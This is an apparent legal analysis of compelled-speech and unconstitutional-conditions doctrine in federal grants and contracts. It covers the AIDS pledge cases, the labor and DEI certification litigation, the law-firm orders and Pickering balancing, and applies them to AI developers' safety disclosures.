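The government also argued that a federal grant could free a group's private money for promoting prostitution. Roberts answered that the government was assuming, without evidence, that federal money would replace private money rather than pay for new work. He said that if the argument were right, *League of Women Voters* would have come out the other way, since a federal grant to a radio station also frees money for editorials. The government's other argument was that recipients who condoned prostitution would confuse its message.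 Roberts replied that the pledge did more than stop recipients from undermining the program, because it made them declare allegiance to a policy.

### Why separate affiliates did not help

In earlier cases, an organisation that could speak through an affiliate usually lost its challenge. The government tried to create that option here while the lawsuit was under way. HHS published guidance in July 2007 and later turned it into a formal rule (HHS 2010). A recipient could work with an affiliate that held a different position on prostitution if the two were sufficiently separate. Officials would consider whether the affiliate was a separate legal entity and whether it had separate staff, accounts, premises and signs. Separate bookkeeping alone was not enough, and no single factor was decisive.

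The government said this let a group either take the pledge and set up an affiliate to express other views, or stay neutral and set up an affiliate to take the pledge and receive the money. Roberts rejected both options. If the affiliate is distinct from the recipient, he reasoned, its speech gives the recipient no way to express its own beliefs. If the public identifies the two with each other, the recipient can express those beliefs only "at the price of evident hypocrisy".

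When a condition bans speech, an affiliate can solve the problem because one organisation stays silent while the other speaks. An affiliate could also help an AI developer whose government contract required detailed reports on the products it covered, since the developer could sell those products through a separate company and keep the reporting duty there. But the developer could not use a subsidiary to escape a duty to declare that advanced AI is dangerous, or that it is safe.

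### Scalia's dissent

Justice Scalia, joined by Justice Clarence Thomas, saw the pledge as a way of choosing suitable partners. He wrote that governments routinely take sides, preferring competition to cartels and weapons development to disarmament, and that they may hire people who agree with them. In his example, officials running a healthy-eating campaign need not hire a gourmet club that has no objection to healthy food but doesn't care whether people eat it. The plaintiffs were similarly neutral.

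Under Scalia's rule, the government could demand only views relevant to the program, so it could not bar companies from bidding on defense contracts for refusing to denounce prostitution. Here the view was relevant because suppressing prostitution was part of the strategy against AIDS. Scalia argued that if the government could disfavor prostitution in the program, it could also do so when choosing who would run the program.

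Justice Scalia, dissenting in 2013, did not see what the distinction between speech inside and outside a program had to do with the First Amendment. He argued that the family-planning program in *Rust* took no position on abortion, so a clinic's campaigning elsewhere did not harm the program. The AIDS program aimed to eliminate prostitution, so a recipient that promoted prostitution would damage the program whether or not it used federal money to do so. He thought the obvious risk that grants would free up private funds was enough, and that demanding evidence of it was naive. He also saw no coercion, because a group that refused the pledge was as free as it had been before the act existed, and the Constitution itself requires legislators and officials to swear an oath.

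Scalia's most troubling objection for the majority concerned how agencies select applicants. They often do so on ideological grounds, as the National Endowment for the Arts could in *Finley*. Scalia thought it impossible to distinguish preferring applicants who share an agency's aims from requiring applicants to commit to those aims. He predicted frequent lawsuits from groups that were denied funding.

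Roberts partly answered Scalia by pointing out that the pledge continued to bind a group after its selection, and that breaking it was grounds for ending the grant. The government had also said that it wanted recipients to adopt its stance, so it was not simply enlisting organisations that already agreed. This reasoning leaves room for an agency to give AI bidders credit for safety frameworks they have already published. A power to cancel a contract because the developer later changed its mind about AI risk would be much closer to the pledge. But Scalia was right that the practical difference can be small, since a company that needs the work may publish a framework in order to win it.

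Scalia's test has the same weakness as *Rust*, because an agency could make almost any opinion relevant to a program by adding a sentence to its statement of purpose.

### The 2020 ruling on foreign affiliates

After 2013 the pledge no longer applied to American organisations, but foreign ones still had to take it. The plaintiffs often worked through affiliates incorporated in other countries that shared their names, logos and messages. They returned to court, arguing that a pledge by a foreign affiliate would distort their own speech. The trial court and the Second Circuit agreed.

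In *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society International, Inc.* (2020), the US Supreme Court reversed the lower court's decision by five votes to three. Justice Brett Kavanaugh wrote for the majority that foreign citizens and organisations outside US territory have no rights under the US Constitution, and that separately incorporated organisations are separate legal units. The foreign affiliates therefore had no First Amendment rights of their own and could not rely on those of the American groups.

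The plaintiffs replied that audiences would attribute the affiliates' pledge to them. Kavanaugh answered that the government had not forced them to have foreign affiliates, and that they could publicly disclaim the pledge. Justice Stephen Breyer, in dissent, thought this overlooked the reasoning of the 2013 decision, which had treated such disclaimers as forced hypocrisy. He wrote that audiences decide who is speaking based on the name and the logo, "not on corporate paperwork they will never see", and asked whether the majority would let the government dictate a story to CNN's Mexican affiliate. He also disputed that the affiliations were voluntary, because foreign governments, and increasingly the US government, often required them.

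Breyer had the better reading of the 2013 opinion, but Kavanaugh's rule is the law. That rule matters for AI companies because many have subsidiaries abroad. Suppose a US agency hires an American developer's British subsidiary for a project in Africa and requires the subsidiary to publish its opinion of the risks of advanced AI. The subsidiary would have no First Amendment claim. The parent could not object merely because readers would take the opinion as its own, and could only disagree publicly.

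The ruling is less helpful to an agency when the American parent itself signs the federal contract, because the parent keeps its First Amendment rights however many foreign subsidiaries it has. The ruling also does not clearly cover a contract that binds only the subsidiary but demands judgments that only the parent's researchers could write. Kavanaugh relied on the fact that the government was not compelling the American groups, and a court might find that such a contract does compel the parent.

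Foreign developers are in a weaker position than American ones. A company that operates entirely from Paris or Beijing could not use the First Amendment to resist a US disclosure condition. A foreign company's separately incorporated American subsidiary probably could, because Kavanaugh's rule about separate legal units should also mean that a subsidiary keeps its own rights when its parent is foreign, although the Court did not decide that.

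The 2020 decision left the 2013 ruling in place for American organisations. Justice Thomas wrote a separate opinion, which no other justice joined, arguing that the 2013 ruling was wrong because the pledge compelled nobody to say anything.

### A program that can be redefined

Roberts admitted in 2013 that the line between what falls inside and outside a program is "hardly clear", partly because a government can always redefine the program to include the condition. He answered this circularity objection by repeating the warning in *Velazquez* against such redefinition, but lower courts cannot determine from that warning where a program ends.

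Judges had already disagreed, on nearly identical facts, about whether the pledge was part of the funded program. In 2007 the federal appeals court in Washington, DC, upheld the same pledge in a challenge by DKT International, a group that distributed condoms abroad. It saw the program as a way of delivering the government's message, so it treated the pledge as part of the program. The Second Circuit and then the Supreme Court saw the program as a way of fighting disease, and the pledge as a condition on the organisations doing that work.

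Under the 2013 opinion, a court can ask what a funding condition adds to the terms that already control how recipients spend the money, and whether a recipient could obey the condition during the project and still be free to say something else afterwards. The answer to the second question does not depend on how the government describes its aims. The Court struck down the pledge requirement even though Congress had made eradicating prostitution an aim of the Leadership Act.

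Neither question would identify every redefinition. Suppose an agency says it is buying both a chatbot and a public report on the developer's safety practices. The agency is paying for the report, and the developer may say what it likes elsewhere. To find a violation, a court would have to decide that the report was never a genuine part of the purchase.

Dorf (2013), in *Connecting the Dots Between the Unconstitutional Conditions Doctrine for Individual Rights*, found it surprising that the Court had not connected the 2013 decision with its limits on conditions attached to federal money for states. The result in cases about those limits can also depend on where one program ends and another begins. In the 2012 Medicaid case, Congress had presented the expansion as an amendment to the existing program, but Chief Justice Roberts treated it as a new one. Courts can therefore reject the government's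 label for a program, at least when the recipients are states.

Some appeals courts have avoided the problem by asking first whether any public money is involved. In 2014 the full Fifth Circuit struck down a Texas law that barred charities from spending the proceeds of licensed bingo games on lobbying. Texas compared the licence to a subsidy, but the money came from the players, so the state could not rely on its freedom to choose what it funds.

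### Beliefs and facts

The 2013 opinion is about beliefs, and Roberts did not say how it applies to facts. Compelled statements of fact still get First Amendment scrutiny, as he had written in *FAIR*, but his reason for striking down the pledge applies less strongly to them. A developer that reports its model's score on a hacking test has not adopted a government opinion, and can still argue that the test is misleading.

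USAID's *Implementation of the United States Leadership Against HIV/AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria Act* (2014), a directive to the agency's contracting staff, required any information that recipients of AIDS program funds gave about condoms in funded projects to be medically accurate and to include both the health benefits and the failure rates. Recipients had to pass this requirement on to their subcontractors. It was not at issue in either decision. It resembles an AI disclosure condition more closely than the pledge does, because it makes a recipient give unfavorable facts about a product but leaves its other speech alone.

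Even that term was not purely factual, because the information also had to be consistent with USAID's fact sheet. This could be a problem for a recipient that disagreed with the agency's reading of the evidence. An AI contract would raise the same problem if it required a developer's description of its model's risks to match an official assessment.

A statement can also be factual in form and still control speech outside the program. A related U.S. Code provision on trafficking victims restricts certain funds to organisations that have stated that they do not promote, support or advocate the legalization or practice of prostitution. A group that campaigns for legalization with private money cannot truthfully sign, so it has to give up either the campaign or the grant, much like the stations in *League of Women Voters*. Kavanaugh listed this provision in 2020 among the conditions Congress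 places on foreign aid, but he was discussing foreign organisations.

In 2022 the full Eighth Circuit appeals court upheld an Arkansas law requiring state contractors to certify that they do not boycott Israel. It reasoned that the certification was incidental to a rule about commercial conduct and did not make contractors endorse a message. On that view, requiring a developer to certify that it ran specified tests would be legally safer than requiring it to state what the tests mean.

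A developer's risk assessment falls somewhere between a statement of fact and the pledge. The government would be asking for the company's opinion without dictating it, which is less intrusive than telling the company what to believe. But a developer that has published the opinion that its model could help someone build a weapon cannot easily take a different position in its advertising. Keeping the assessment confidential would reduce that effect, because customers would never see it. Confidentiality might not be a complete defence, since the Court struck down the pledge even though recipients made it in an award document and did not have to announce it publicly.

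### Grants and purchases

The plaintiffs in 2013 received money to carry out aid projects, and the Court did not say whether its rule also covers government purchases. The agencies had not treated purchases as different. HHS defined the "recipients" who had to take the pledge to include contractors. After the ruling, USAID exempted American contractors and subcontractors along with American grantees. This agency policy doesn't bind a court, but it shows that the government did not try to keep the pledge for domestic purchases.

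USAID drew a more useful distinction in its rules for foreign contractors. It exempted those selling commercial goods and services, such as medicines, freight and data management, from the pledge. It kept the pledge for contractors that served patients directly, trained local staff, gave policy advice or made management decisions for a recipient, probably because a counsellor's opinion of prostitution might affect an AIDS program, while a freight company's does not.

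An ordinary chatbot subscription looks more like a freight contract than a counselling program. The funded program is little more than the supply of a working product, so a court should be reluctant to treat the developer's general views about AI as part of it. The agency has a stronger claim to facts about the model it is buying, because it needs them to use the model safely. If the agency hires the developer to write public advice on AI risks, it can specify much more of the content, because it is paying for the speech itself.

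A court might also decide a purchasing case using Pickering balancing instead of the inside and outside test. The Supreme Court has used this balancing when an agency punishes a contractor for speaking, though neither the 2013 nor the 2020 majority discussed it. A judge would weigh the developer's interest in its speech against the agency's interest in running its operations, and would not have to define the program first.

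## What a contractor or grantee can be made to say

A judge who uses Pickering balancing in a purchasing case still has to look at what the agency wants the company to say. Governments ask contractors and grantees for statements of four kinds:

- facts, such as how often a model completed a hacking task in testing
- notices that officials write and the company displays, such as a poster telling staff how to report a safety problem
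- certifications that the company obeys a law or has finished a task
- beliefs, for example that advanced AI threatens humanity

Statements of belief are the hardest for the government to require, because of the Supreme Court's 2013 ruling on the prostitution pledge. But judges have blocked even contractor rules that asked for little more than facts, and they have disagreed about whether the same certification is lawful.

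### Alleged violations of labor law

The main ruling against a factual disclosure condition concerned employers' legal records. In July 2014 President Barack Obama signed an executive order requiring companies bidding for federal contracts worth more than $500,000 to report any violations of fourteen labor laws in the previous three years. Winners had to update the list every six months. The reports would go into a public database, and contracting officers would use them to judge whether a bidder had the integrity to do the work. A bidder with a bad record might have to sign an agreement to improve, or lose the contract.

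Contractors' trade groups sued. On October 24, 2016, the day before the rules took effect, Judge Marcia Crone of the federal trial court for eastern Texas blocked the reporting duty nationwide in *Associated Builders and Contractors of Southeast Texas v. Rung*.

Crone objected mainly that the definition of a violation included agency accusations that no judge had tested. The National Labor Relations Board handles disputes over union rights, and its general counsel issues more than 1,200 complaints a year. A company would have had to report such a complaint as a violation even while contesting it. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which handles job discrimination, issues more than 3,000 findings of reasonable cause a year and takes only about 150 cases to court. Contractors would have had to report those findings too, even if they were unrelated to government work.

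Crone held that this was probably compelled speech. She reasoned that the reports did not qualify for the lenient *Zauderer* test, which applies to purely factual and uncontroversial disclosures, because a company would be presenting an agency employee's opinion as an established violation. She compared the rule to a Securities and Exchange Commission rule that made companies disclose their use of minerals from war zones. The federal appeals court in Washington, DC, had struck down part of that rule, objecting that the government was making companies "publicly condemn" themselves. The court also held that a company's freedom to add its own explanation did not cure the problem, and Crone cited that holding against the government's argument that contractors could post mitigating details.

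The government also had little evidence that the reports would help it choose better contractors. Most of the studies it cited covered the most severe violations, in closed cases. Nobody had shown that an untested accusation about a private building job predicts poor work on a government one, and the Labor Department admitted that many of the reported items would not affect decisions about integrity. Officials estimated the first-year cost to contractors at about $458 million and could not quantify the benefits.

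*Rung* is a useful but weak precedent for an AI developer. Its most important step for disclosure conditions is Crone's claim that being a buyer does not entitle the government to compel speech as a condition of eligibility. She supported it with *Perry* and with a 1996 Supreme Court decision about a towing company that a city had dropped from its list of contractors. In both cases, a government was accused of punishing people for their own political speech or choices, not of asking a seller for information. Crone did not mention the 2013 pledge ruling or ask whether any of the reports fell inside the work the government was paying for. Even if she had, she probably would have blocked most of the rule, because it covered private jobs.

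Her standard of review is also unclear. She described the minerals case as requiring narrow tailoring to a "substantial" interest, then faulted the labor rule for not serving a "compelling" one, which is a tougher test. The accusations were more reliable than her opinion suggests. According to figures she cited, the Labor Board won 88% of its cases before its own judges and members in fiscal 2015, and appeals courts enforced 80% of its decisions at least in part.

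No appeals court reviewed the ruling, because Congress repealed the rules in 2017. The First Amendment was only one of several grounds for the injunction. Crone also found that the president had probably exceeded his authority over procurement and that the rules denied contractors a fair hearing, so the injunction might well have stood without the First Amendment holding.

In *Rung*, Crone left in force the same executive order's requirement that contractors give workers a statement with each paycheck, listing hours, overtime, pay and deductions, and whether the company classed them as independent contractors. She found that the challengers had not shown they were likely to defeat this requirement, but did not explain why. The likely reason is that these are facts an employer already has about people working on the government's contract. She also described, without criticizing it, an older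 duty to report legal proceedings that arose from government contracts or grants and had reached a final outcome.

So *Rung* leaves room for much AI disclosure. An agency that asks for a model's score on a specified test, or for the number of times the model got around its restrictions during the agency's own use, is asking for facts about the product it is buying. The clause would look more like Obama's rule if it labeled every outside complaint a "safety violation" and made the developer publish the list, including complaints about products the agency doesn't use. Before asking for each item, an agency can also write down how it will use the information, so that it has the kind of evidence the Labor Department lacked.

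### Posters that the government writes

A requirement to post a notice is less demanding in one respect, because the company doesn't have to make any statement about itself. On May 20, 2010, the Labor Department issued a rule requiring nearly all federal contractors to post a notice of their employees' rights under national labor law, including the right to organize a union. Trade groups objected that the poster forced employers to express views on unions. According to Parker Poe's *Federal Court Rejects Challenge to Contractor Labor Posting Requirements* (2015), a law firm's summary, they argued that their members had to post pro-union information or give up federal contracts.

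A contractor that refused could lose its contract or, after a chance at a hearing, be banned from future ones. The content of the notice was also not entirely neutral. According to the court's opinion in *Nat'l Ass'n of Mfrs. v. Perez* (2015), the department refused to add more about workers' rights to object to certain union fees, citing a lack of space and the president's decision to revoke an earlier notice that had explained those rights more explicitly.

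The federal trial court in Washington upheld the rule on May 7, 2015. It held that the poster did not violate employers' First Amendment rights and that the department had adopted the rule properly, as the law firm FordHarrison reported in *Federal Court Upholds Federal Contractor Union Notice Requirement*.

Before *Perez*, the Labor Board had tried to make employers in general post a notice of the same rights, whether or not they held government contracts. The appeals court in Washington struck that rule down in 2013. *Federal Contractors Not Released from Notice Posting Requirement*, another alert from the firm, explains that the court found the rule violated employers' free speech rights, as protected by the First Amendment and by a section of labor law on employer speech. Contractors still had to post the Labor Department's version of the notice.

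These two rulings are about as close as the case law comes to a direct comparison between a mandate and a condition, and the courts struck down the mandate but upheld the condition. The 2013 decision, however, relied on the labor statute, which gives employers' speech about unions its own protection, so it doesn't prove that the Constitution alone would have stopped the mandate. *Perez* is a single trial court's decision, and its result would probably not carry over to every poster. An agency that made a grant depend on posting an abortion notice like the one in *NIFLA* would face the same objection to the message, even if it had a better argument about consent.

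Officials already know everything in a notice, but requiring one can still get them safety information indirectly. A clause could require a developer to post, at the sites where employees work on the agency's contract, instructions for reporting safety problems to the agency. That would closely resemble the labor poster, which also tells workers about their rights and leaves the employer free to disagree.

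### Dealings with a disfavored law firm

A demand for plain facts can still be unconstitutional because of what the government plans to do with the answers. In March and April 2025, President Donald Trump issued executive orders against four law firms whose clients or causes he opposed: Perkins Coie, Jenner & Block, WilmerHale and Susman Godfrey. Each order made government contractors disclose any business they did with the firm and whether it was related to the subject of the contract. Agencies would then review those companies' contracts and try to end any for which the firm had been hired.

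All four firms sued, and trial judges in Washington permanently blocked each order in full, as the last ruling, *Susman Godfrey LLP v. Executive Office of the President* (2025), recounts. Susman argued, among other things, that the order against it placed unconstitutional conditions on government contracts.

In *Jenner & Block LLP v. U.S. Department of Justice* (2025), Judge John Bates found that the firm's most straightforward claim was retaliation. A firm has to show that it engaged in protected speech, that the government's response would deter a person of ordinary firmness from speaking again, and that the speech caused the response. Jenner easily showed protected speech, because Trump's order against the firm criticized its lawsuits for transgender people and asylum seekers. Judges usually have to guess about deterrence, but Bates could point to several other firms that had made deals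 with the administration. Trump revoked his order against Paul Weiss, for example, after it agreed to political neutrality in choosing clients and to the equivalent of $40 million in free legal work.

The contracting section severely threatened Jenner because more than 40% of its revenue came from government contractors, subcontractors or their affiliates. Bates held that the executive branch's discretion over contracts did not make the section lawful, since the government was using that discretion to punish speech.

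These rulings are less informative about a contractor's own right to stay silent, because the law firms sued and the contractors who would have filled in the disclosures were not in court. A judge who finds that an entire order is retaliation doesn't need to decide whether the disclosure term would be lawful on its own. *Brief of Amicus Curiae Institute for Justice* (Field and Sherman, 2026), filed on appeal by a nonprofit law firm, argues that the disclosure terms would be unconstitutional even if the rest of each order were not, and that they had received little attention despite being among the most troubling parts of the orders.

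Field and Sherman relied on *Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta*, a 2021 Supreme Court decision. California had required charities that raised money in the state to give its attorney general a tax form naming their largest donors. The state promised to keep the forms confidential. The Court struck down the requirement 6–3. Chief Justice Roberts reasoned that people may stop supporting a group if officials can learn of their support, even when the public cannot. A government's demand for such names must be substantially related to an important interest and narrowly tailored to it.

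California's disclosure requirement failed because it was not narrowly tailored. The state collected the forms from tens of thousands of charities a year to police fraud, but its investigators rarely used them to open a case, and they could have asked a suspect charity for its form later. The state's promise to keep the forms confidential did little to help its case, partly because it had accidentally posted nearly 2,000 of them on its public website.

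The law-firm orders do badly under that test. An agency has good reason to ask whether the lawyers advising a contractor on a government project also represent someone on the other side of it, but no comparable reason to ask which firm handles the company's unrelated patent disputes. Congress has worried about a similar misuse of contractor disclosures. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Presidential Authority to Impose Requirements on Federal Contractors*, the defense authorization law for fiscal 2012 barred the heads of defense agencies from demanding political information from contractors. Congress wanted to prevent an executive order that would have required contractors to disclose their political spending.

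*Bonta* protects association, so it gives a developer little help against a demand for test results. A model's score on a biology test does not reveal whom the developer associates with. The decision matters more when a clause demands names. It might ask which advocacy groups the developer funds, which outside researchers tested a model or which employees objected to its release. Agencies could most easily defend the question about outside testers, because the answer helps them judge how good the testing was. The question about advocacy groups closely resembles the donor forms, and a promise to keep the answer confidential would not by itself resolve the objection.

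The government appealed all four losses, and three judges of the federal appeals court in Washington heard the cases together on May 14, 2026. Morgan (2026), in *Perkins Coie v. DOJ Oral Argument*, wrote that much of the roughly two-hour hearing was about whether judges may restore security clearances. Morgan took this focus on the remedy as a sign that the judges thought the orders unlawful, but that is a guess from their questions, and Morgan's organization had filed a brief supporting the firms. Anyone relying on the four rulings would need to check what the appeals court has done since.

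The government's lawyers argued that the orders interfered only with "commercial association", meaning business relationships, which get weaker constitutional protection than political ones. Paul Clement, who argued for the firms, answered that the president cannot punish a business for expressive speech whatever the merits of that distinction. The government's argument would matter to AI companies if a court accepted it. Law firms can say that their clients' lawsuits are political expression, but a cloud provider or chip supplier would find that argument harder to make. An agency would therefore probably have a stronger legal position when asking a developer about its suppliers than about its lawyers.

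### Certifying compliance with anti-discrimination law

The largest group of recent cases concerns certifications, almost all of them about diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) programs. In January 2025 Trump ordered agencies to put two terms into every contract and grant. According to the law firm Ogletree Deakins, the recipient had to agree that obeying federal anti-discrimination laws was material to the government's decision to pay it, which makes fraud penalties easier to impose. It also had to certify that it did not operate "any programs promoting DEI" that violate those laws.

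Read literally, the promise only requires a recipient to obey laws that already bind it. The dispute is over whether a recipient can safely rely on that reading. If officials consider more programs illegal than courts do, a cautious organization will drop lawful programs, and perhaps stop talking about diversity at all, to avoid an accusation of fraud.

Judge Adam Abelson of the federal trial court in Maryland accepted this argument in February 2025 and blocked the certification. In an opinion quoted by the National Law Review, he found that contractors could not tell which of their programs broke the law and would tend "to apply an overinclusive definition of illegal DEI". He saw this as the kind of control over speech that the 2013 pledge ruling forbids.

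Two months later a federal judge in Chicago reached a similar result in a suit by Chicago Women in Trades, a nonprofit that prepares women for skilled construction jobs. The certification covered any program the group ran, including those no federal grant paid for. The government also would not tell the court which programs it considered unlawful. The judge barred the Labor Department from enforcing the certification against any of its grantees or contractors. Bloomberg Government's *Trump’s Anti-DEI Efforts Struggle Under Federal Judges’ Scrutiny* lists the case among a handful in which courts found the administration's policies both unconstitutionally vague and contrary to the First Amendment. In October 2025 the judge refused to narrow the injunction, although the Supreme Court had by then warned lower courts against orders that protect people who did not sue.

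Other judges read the same words differently. In *National Urban League v. Trump* (2025), a judge in Washington declined to block the certification, largely because nobody has a constitutional right to run a program that breaks anti-discrimination law. On February 6, 2026, the Fourth Circuit, the appeals court that covers Maryland, vacated Abelson's injunction. The certification targets only programs that violate existing law, according to the Ogletree alert *Fourth Circuit's Narrow Ruling on Anti-DEI Executive Orders* (JD Supra). The court did not define unlawful DEI or endorse the administration's view of it.

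The Fourth Circuit's ruling depended on the plaintiffs having brought a facial challenge, which attacks a rule as written and is difficult to win. Pillsbury's *Fourth Circuit Anti-DEI Executive Orders Likely Not Facially Unconstitutional* explains that the plain text of the orders was not enough to support an injunction on that basis. The court left room for later suits over how the administration interprets and applies the orders, so a university that loses a grant over a lawful scholarship could still sue.

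### The contractor clause of 2026

In March 2026 Trump issued a second order, for contractors only, with tighter wording. It bars "racially discriminatory DEI activities", defined to cover "disparate treatment based on race or ethnicity" in areas such as hiring, contracting and access to programs (quoted by the law firm Arnold & Porter in *Federal Contractors Face New Compliance Risks, Litigation Possibilities*, 2026). According to an explainer from the civil rights group LDF (2026), a contractor certifies that it does not engage in such activities in connection with performing the contract.

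| | January 2025 certification | March 2026 clause |
|---|---|---|
| Who is bound | Contractors and grantees | Contractors and subcontractors |
| Conduct covered | DEI programs that violate federal anti-discrimination law | Treating people differently by race or ethnicity, in listed activities |
| Reach | Any program the recipient operates | Work under the contract that contains the clause |

University and minority-contractor groups challenged the new clause, and the case went to Abelson again. The plaintiffs worried, for example, that the clause would prevent research on how diseases affect different racial groups. On October 14, 2026, Abelson declined to block the order, writing that it "only prohibits contractors from engaging in conduct that is already prohibited by federal law" (quoted in Wiessner, 2026, *US judge won’t block Trump order targeting DEI by federal contractors*).

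According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *National Association of Diversity Officers in Higher Education v. Trump*, the plaintiffs argued that the order was overbroad, meaning that it restricted too much protected speech compared with the conduct it could lawfully forbid. Judge Abelson disagreed because the order defined its key term. He also held that the order imposed no unconstitutional condition, since it required compliance with laws that the plaintiffs had not challenged. He held that it was not too vague because it gave contractors adequate notice of what they could not do and applied only to work under the contract containing the clause.

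Although they had lost, the plaintiffs welcomed the decision, saying in a joint statement that it gave "much-needed reassurance" to thousands of contractors (Sanchez, 2026, *Judge Rules Trump's Anti-DEI Order for Contractors Can Stand, Clarifies Scope*). Two weeks later they dropped the case, keeping the right to file again, and cited the narrow reading and three concessions by the government. The government had agreed that noting a correlation between race and a medical condition is not intentional discrimination, that the order does not forbid talking about historical racial disparities, and that using enforcement to retaliate against protected speech would conflict with the First Amendment.

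A trial judge's reading does not bind other courts, and the administration could still test its limits. Nineteen states and Washington, DC, are challenging the same order in the same court. In September 2026 the government asked the court to dismiss that suit, arguing that the order falls within well-settled law, as Law360's *Feds Seek To Throw Out States' Challenge To DEI Contract EO* reported.

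### Why the certifications fared differently

The wording of the 2026 clause only partly explains the pattern, because the Fourth Circuit also let the broader 2025 wording stand. The judges disagreed mainly about whether to take a promise to obey the law at face value.

If the certification is read as only a promise to obey existing discrimination law, *FAIR* nearly decides the case, even for programs the government doesn't fund, because Congress can forbid racial discrimination by law. The Fourth Circuit's view and Abelson's second ruling are consistent with this. The judge in Chicago instead considered how a grantee would have to behave when nobody would say what the promise meant. If recipients have to guess, the certification also discourages lawful speech, and its reach beyond the funded program becomes a serious problem under the 2013 ruling.

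The Chicago judge better explained how the certification affects a small nonprofit. A group that depends on grants will not risk a fraud case to find out whether its outreach to women is legal. But the Fourth Circuit had a fair point about remedies. A court that blocks a promise to obey the law because it expects officials to misread that law is ruling on enforcement that hasn't happened yet. The October concessions suggest a workable compromise, in which a court lets the clause stand but gets the government to commit to a narrow meaning, though this helps only contractors who hear about the commitment and trust it.

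*Speiser* gives the challengers limited support. The California veterans won because they had to prove their own loyalty, but in a fraud case over a certification, the government has to prove that the statement was false and that the signer knew it or was reckless about it. The 2026 order does put contractors slightly closer to the veterans' position. Arnold & Porter notes that they must also provide records to demonstrate compliance, so in practice they do some of the work of proving their innocence.

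The government has also lost on grounds other than speech. On June 29, 2026, a federal court in Seattle blocked enforcement of DEI and gender-related grant conditions against a group of local governments. That case and the Maryland one rested on different legal theories, according to HR Law Watch's *Two Recent Court Decisions Shape the Trump Administration’s DEI Executive Orders* (2026). Bloomberg Government reports that several courts ruled against the administration on the separation of powers, meaning that the president had used authority that belongs to Congress. A court could block an AI disclosure term for the same reason, even if its content raised no First Amendment problem.

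For AI, these cases favor certifications about specific acts. Before signing, a developer can check a statement such as "We ran these four tests on this model before delivery." Certifying that "This model complies with all applicable AI safety law" is riskier while courts are still working out what the state statutes require, although a court following the Fourth Circuit would probably uphold that certification on its face. No body of law defines what "This model is safe" means, so a company signing it would have to decide what level of risk counts as safe and could face fraud penalties over that judgment.

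Certifications also give an agency little information. A signed statement that a developer ran four tests doesn't include the results. It mostly gives the government someone to hold responsible if the statement is false. An agency would learn much more from the records requirement in the 2026 order than from the certification, and Abelson's ruling was based on the ban on discrimination, not the records requirement. An agency that wants to know how a model performed would do better to ask for the test logs and have the developer certify them.

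### Statements of belief

No court has yet accepted that the government may make an American contractor profess a political belief in return for ordinary commercial work. The 2013 ruling involved grants, but the rule that the government may not prescribe opinions is older than any of the funding cases. Bates opened the Jenner opinion with that rule, quoting the Supreme Court's 1943 decision that schools could not force children to salute the flag.

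A demand for a belief can look like a demand for one of the other kinds of statement. The clause "the contractor certifies that it is committed to preventing catastrophic risks from AI" is worded as a certification, but no law defines the commitment and no record could prove it. A developer that thinks such risks are exaggerated could not honestly sign it. An agency can usually get what it needs by asking about conduct, such as whether the company has a procedure for stopping a model's release and when it last used that procedure.

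Governments can also obtain statements of principle without having to defend the request in court. Besides Paul Weiss, at least eight large law firms made deals with the Trump administration to avoid orders against them. They promised hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of free legal work on initiatives the president supported, and some also affirmed that they would not engage in illegal DEI discrimination. The four firms that refused to bargain won in the trial courts. A developer with large federal contracts could likewise decide that signing a statement about AI risk is preferable to a lawsuit, and then no judge would rule on whether the government was allowed to ask for it.

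## The free speech rights of companies that sell to the government

A company that criticizes a government customer, or turns down one of its terms, risks losing the business. The Supreme Court's rules for that situation began with *Pickering v. Board of Education* (1968). Marvin Pickering, an Illinois high school teacher, wrote to a local newspaper in 1964 attacking the school board's spending on athletics and its efforts to raise money, and the board fired him. The Court weighed his interest as a citizen in speaking about public matters against the board's interest, as an employer, in running its schools efficiently. It ruled for Pickering, even though some of his figures were wrong, because the letter had not disrupted his teaching.

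Later cases turned Pickering balancing into a series of questions:

1. Did the employee speak on a matter of public concern, as opposed to a private grievance?
2. Was the speech a substantial or motivating factor in what the government did?
3. If so, can the government show that it would have done the same thing anyway?
4. If it cannot, do its interests in running its operations outweigh the speech?

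The Court extended this protection to contractors in two cases decided on the same day in 1996. Keen Umbehr hauled trash under a contract with Wabaunsee County, Kansas. He wrote newspaper columns accusing the county of mismanagement and of breaking the state's open-meetings law, and the commissioners voted to end his contract. In *Board of County Commissioners v. Umbehr*, the Court held 7–2 that he could sue, and that judges should use Pickering balancing, adjusted because the county was a customer and not an employer. Justice O'Connor thought that both sides usually have somewhat less at stake in a government contract than in government employment.

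*O'Hare Truck Service v. City of Northlake* concerned a towing company that the police called from a rotating list. The city removed the company from the list after its owner refused to contribute to the mayor's campaign and supported the mayor's opponent. The Court again ruled 7–2 for the contractor. When a government punishes a contractor for political allegiance alone, it has to show that allegiance is a reasonable requirement for the work, which it isn't for towing cars. A developer that loses a contract for supporting an official's opponent would therefore have a simpler case than one that loses it for attacking an agency's AI policy, because in the second case a judge would have to weigh the agency's reasons.

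### Speech the government requires

The government punished Umbehr and the owner of O'Hare for having spoken or taken sides, whereas a company under a disclosure condition loses the contract for staying silent. The Supreme Court considered whether Pickering balancing suits compelled speech in *Janus v. AFSCME* (2018). Illinois required public employees who declined to join a union to pay it a fee for representing them. Mark Janus, a child-support specialist who disagreed with the union's bargaining positions, objected to paying about $45 a month. The Court ruled for him 5–4.

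Justice Samuel Alito doubted that the test fit because courts had developed it for decisions about individual employees, while the fee applied to thousands of people at once. A blanket rule, he said, puts a heavier burden on the government. The test also assumes that an employee's speech might interfere with the work, which rarely explains why an employer would need its staff to express something they don't believe. Alito accepted that an employer may dictate what employees say as part of their jobs. Justice Elena Kagan, in dissent, argued that the fee was ordinary workforce management and that the logic of *Pickering* supported it.

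*Janus* involved employees paying for a union's advocacy, so it is unclear whether the ruling applies to a company reporting on its own product. But the exception for job duties should help an agency that asks for test results on a model it is buying, because writing the report is part of the work, much as writing a memo is part of a civil servant's job. The exception does not support a clause that requires the developer to publish its opinion of AI risk in general, so it makes roughly the same distinction as the 2013 pledge ruling. The point about blanket rules is a bigger problem for agencies, which prefer to put the same clause in every contract.

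The law is also unclear on whether a company that has never sold to the government is protected. The Supreme Court expressly left that question open in *Umbehr*. The Third Circuit refused to extend the protection to such bidders in *McClintock v. Eichelberger* (1999), while the Fifth Circuit allowed a rejected bidder to sue in *Oscar Renda Contracting v. City of Lubbock* (2006). The Fifth Circuit has the better view, because the Supreme Court had already protected job applicants from political tests in 1990, and the threat of retaliation can silence a new bidder as easily as an existing supplier.

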